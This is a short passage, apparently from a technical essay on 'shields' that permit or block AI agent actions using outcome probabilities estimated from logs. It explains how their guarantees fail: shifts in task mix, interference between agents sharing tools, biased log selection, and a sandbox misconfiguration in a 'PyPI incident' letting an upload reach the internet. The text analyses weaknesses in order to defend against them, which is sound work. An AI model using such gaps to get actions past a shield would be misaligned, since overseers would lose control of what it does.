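A change in the mix of tasks does not affect the guarantee if the yes-or-no facts the shield tracks capture everything that matters to the outcome. If legal letters carry a risk that invoices do not, and none of the facts distinguishes them, the probabilities estimated from old logs will be wrong for the new mix. Agents that share a workspace can cause a similar error when one agent's actions change how the tools respond to another's.

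The selection of logs also matters for a shield. Engineers need an unbiased sample of how the environment responds, though the logged runs need not be clean. Leaving out aborted runs could hide the outcomes that the shield should prevent.

A shield might not have prevented the PyPI incident. Engineers who believed the test environment was sealed might have listed "package stored in the sandbox" as the only outcome of an upload. The shield could then have permitted the upload for any model, and its certificate would have been false as soon as the misconfiguration connected the sandbox to the internet.
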